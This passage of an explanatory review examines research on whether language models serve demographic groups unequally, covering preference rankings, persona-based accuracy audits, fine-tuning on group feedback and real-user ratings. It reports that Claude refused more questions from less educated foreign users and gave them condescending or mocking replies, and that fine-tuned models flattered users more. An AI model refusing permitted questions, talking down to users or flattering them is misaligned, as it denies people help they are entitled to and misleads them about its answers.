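η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the person's age group, ethnicity and politics.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, was first among that older group in both countries.

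A change in rank doesn't show how much a group's preferences differ, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Suppose people prefer the higher of two neighbouring models in 47% of comparisons and the lower one in 43%, with 10% ties. If the models are evenly spaced, one ranked three places above another wins only 51% of comparisons and loses 39%. Sampling error can easily reorder models this close. Older people also saw less difference between models. On task performance, the quality closest to helpfulness, they declared a tie in 39% of comparisons, compared with 32% for the youngest group.

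Participants chose their own topics, so different age groups may have tested the models on different things. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, their rankings could differ even if they valued the same qualities in an answer. The study also didn't stratify by gender, education or income.

All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter. Petrova and colleagues have released the data, so others can check the rankings.

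HUMAINE doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because its 28 models differ in size, training data and every stage of training. It also can't show which group is worst served, because comparisons only reveal which model a group prefers. A group that dislikes all the models can produce the same ranking as one that likes them all.

Direct ratings come closer to showing how satisfied a group is. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate five answers each from a shared pool. The answers were a small model's responses to prompts about gender, and the model had no safety training. People aged 51 to 60 rated the answers 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did, though the percentage probably refers to the odds of giving a higher rating. Gender, politics and ethnicity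 had no significant effect on helpfulness ratings.

This result agrees with HUMAINE that age matters most, but it comes from a single weak model and a narrow set of prompts, so it is thin evidence about current assistants. Older participants' ratings didn't differ significantly from younger participants' on the other four qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, so they weren't simply stricter raters. Other traits mattered more for those qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

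### Changing only the stated identity

Researchers can test whether a model treats users differently by asking it the same question several times and changing only the description of the user. Any systematic difference in the answers then comes from the description.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models a short user biography followed by a multiple-choice question. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography.

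The biographies in that test differed in many ways besides education. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another, in heavy dialect, a man from a small Texas town who fishes and fixes cars. The biographies in a second test had nearly identical wording and hobbies and differed only in education or country. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

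| Stated user | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 67.4% | 94.1% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 77.0% | 94.8% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 74.3% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

GPT-4 was about equally accurate for everyone. Llama 3 got worse with any biography and did nearly as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. Of the three models, only Claude Opus followed the pattern in the paper's title, with a drop of 26 points for the less educated Iranian.

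Refusals explain part of the drop, because the accuracy figures count them as incorrect. Across the experiments, Claude refused 3.8% of questions from highly educated foreign users, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 10.9% from less educated foreign users. Neither trait had much effect alone, and if their effects added up, the last figure would be about 3.5%. HUMAINE's formula adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics in this way, so it would miss a disadvantage that affects only people with a particular combination of traits.

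When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they judged 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of these replies were in broken English and described life in "my village". The model may have been playing the character in the biography rather than talking down to the user, which would also be a failure, but a different one.

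Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have contributed. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their beliefs, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't test them because it didn't include the same models before RLHF. The models are also from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures.

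More recent models show smaller differences when the description is a plain statement such as "I am a senior citizen". In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such identities on three models and measured how far each identity's score lay from the average over all identities. The typical distance was below one percentage point in ten of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The largest was 4.5 points, for the open model gpt-oss-20B on a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied most with education, as in the earlier study.

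Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to tell true answers from false ones. The probe was right 86–87% of the time regardless of the identity stated in the prompt, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8%. So the information needed for a correct answer was equally available for every identity, and the differences arose when the model produced its answer.

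Their remedy removes irrelevant identity details from the question before the model answers it. This cut the differences between identities by 77% on average, which is unsurprising because the model then receives nearly the same question each time. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and it increased the differences in how often models refused harmful requests by 32%.

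A model can be equally accurate for different groups of users but answer them in different tones. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B 30 requests for career advice. They sent each request once for each of eight user identities, which combined age, gender and immigrant status. Neither model refused anyone. But GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" or "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the US. Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

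These differences are small and may be due to chance. The paper defines hedging as the number of hedging words per 100 words, but every average it prints is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the figures are probably counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 answers to younger American men and 12 in 30 answers to older American women. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues ran 224 tests, comparing every pair of identities on four measures for both models. About 11 of these would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and the paper doesn't correct for this. It presents the results as a starting point for further studies. No users rated the answers, and cautious career advice isn't necessarily worse.

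Linking such differences to training requires comparing the same model before and after training. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) does this for 11 models released in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The models judged texts, for example by rating how offensive they were, with or without a demographic profile of the person whose judgement they should match. Adding the profile brought the base models' ratings closer to the real ratings of every group. It brought the instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, mainly for offensiveness. The paper attributes this to stereotyped expectations of the groups.

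This is better evidence that post-training can affect groups unequally than any comparison between unrelated models. Still, instruction tuning usually combines supervised examples with preference training, so the result can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Predicting how a group would judge a text also differs from helping a member of that group.

### Training on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues used their ratings to test whether it matters who gives the feedback. They used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training one version of each on women's ratings and another on men's. They did the same for liberal and conservative raters and for white and Black raters, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. The table shows the average difference across the seven models.

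| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences are three to five percentage points, and all are statistically significant. Training on one quality had no significant effect on the other. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change how emotionally aware the answers were.

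The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but these results don't show who benefits. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than other participants did, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. In that case, a lower score from GPT-4o-mini means only that the model moved less towards what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware. Black users might prefer the model trained on Black participants' ratings even though it scored lower. Ali and colleagues would have had to show both models to both groups to find out.

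GPT-4o-mini's scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The remaining errors could still produce a five-point difference between two models if they fall unevenly. The overall agreement figure also doesn't measure agreement with each group of raters, and the results on instruction-tuned judges suggest that the judge may match some groups better than others.

Within each group, raters' agreement about toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings therefore averages over women who often disagree, just as a pooled reward model averages over everyone.

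Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for training on the average rating of each answer and 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer, but averaging also removes the disagreement and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity the least, by 0.039, but that model had far less data because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers.

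None of these experiments scored helpfulness after training. The demographic comparisons used only DPO. In a separate test on the combined ratings, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO, so differences between groups of raters might be much smaller in a model trained with GRPO.

Training a model for a population may not make its answers more like that population's. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models' answers to survey questions with those of real respondents, before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture. Within Germany, German fine-tuning improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican fine-tuning did no better within Mexico. On average, the match became slightly worse in both countries. The study measures similarity to survey answers rather than helpfulness, but it shows that a model trained for a group needs to be tested against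 that group.

### Real users rate fine-tuned models

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did ask the people who had supplied the feedback. (The lead author is Hannah Rose Kirk, who didn't write the summarisation study described earlier, and the PRISM dataset is unrelated to the 2026 paper called *PRISM*.) In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models for the dataset. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

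- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through its developer's own preference training
- a pooled model, trained with DPO on the feedback of all the PRISM participants together
- a personalised model, trained on the same feedback with a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each person
- a prompted model, which received a description of the user but no further training.

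Each participant held four conversations with every model, on topics that included personal values, controversial issues and emotional wellbeing. The table shows how often participants chose each model's first response and how their 0-to-100 ratings of the whole conversation differed from those of the base model.

| Model | First response chosen | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | n/a |
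| Pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the pooled feedback of a varied population produced most of the gain, and the personal codes added only about 1.5 points. The advantage was similar for every topic, including emotional wellbeing, which was not a training topic. However, these averages could hide a group that became worse off. An average gain of 4.3 points could come from a gain of 5.3 for 90% of people and a loss of 5 for the other 10%.

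Longer answers account for much of the pooled model's advantage. Its first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57, so the 49-character difference would multiply them by about 1.25, compared with the pooled model's actual advantage of 1.31. The personalised model kept a significant lead after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

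Higher ratings may also partly reflect flattery rather than more helpful answers. A model judge found that the fine-tuned models flattered users more and behaved more like a friend. Among answers of equal length, participants rated the more flattering ones higher. Whether an answer was specific and concrete had the largest effect on its rating, and fine-tuning also made answers more specific and concrete.

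The prompted model's result is relevant to the identity audits because some participants talked to a version that was given only facts such as their age, gender and employment. Its average rating was 52, compared with 59 for a version with a fuller profile and 65 for the personalised model. The prompted models gave the shortest answers, which explains much of their disadvantage. Participants also rated inferring their preferences from information such as demographics or chat history as less acceptable than asking people for their judgements (52.5 against 74.2 out of 100).

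In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant using that person's profile. Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the human ones, but they were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's own conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help to decide which model most people like, but they are poor substitutes for people with unusual preferences.

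### No direct test of diversity-preserving updates

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same human preferences, one with a standard update and the other with a diversity-preserving update such as DARLING or MARA. People from several user groups would then rate both models' helpfulness without knowing which was which. A brief search of the literature in October 2026 found no such study. *PRISM-X* comes closest, but neither of its fine-tuned models was trained with an update designed to preserve diversity.

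In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) also used the PRISM data. They adapted a model to each person's sensitivity to toxic language, and all seven methods brought the model's answers 28–47% closer to that person's estimated sensitivity. The results varied between demographic groups, and in one case the adaptation made the match worse. But none of the methods retrained the model, and the answers were assessed by an automatic classifier rather than by the users.

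Comparing averages for demographic groups would not be enough for the direct test. In the coffee-and-tea example, a standard update with a small β satisfies more people on the first request than a policy that matches preference shares, but it almost never suggests tea. If 60% of every age group wanted coffee, every age group would appear worse off under the matching policy, even though it would serve tea drinkers of all ages far better. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to record what each person wants before the test, as the PRISM dataset does with written statements of preference.

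Studies of helpfulness across user groups would also need to let people ask for more than one answer, because a policy that gives varied answers helps most when people ask repeatedly. Most of the studies of real users collected one answer from each model at a time, so they can't measure this benefit.

Gains in helpfulness are also harder to measure for small groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that recording participants' demographic traits doesn't guarantee enough data about people who share several of them. With all 530 participants, *PRISM-X* measured the pooled model's gain of 4.3 points to within about 1.3 points either way. For a group that made up 5% of the sample, or about 27 people, the margin would be nearly 6 points, more than the gain. To measure that group's gain as precisely as the overall one, researchers would need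 to recruit about 530 people from the group.
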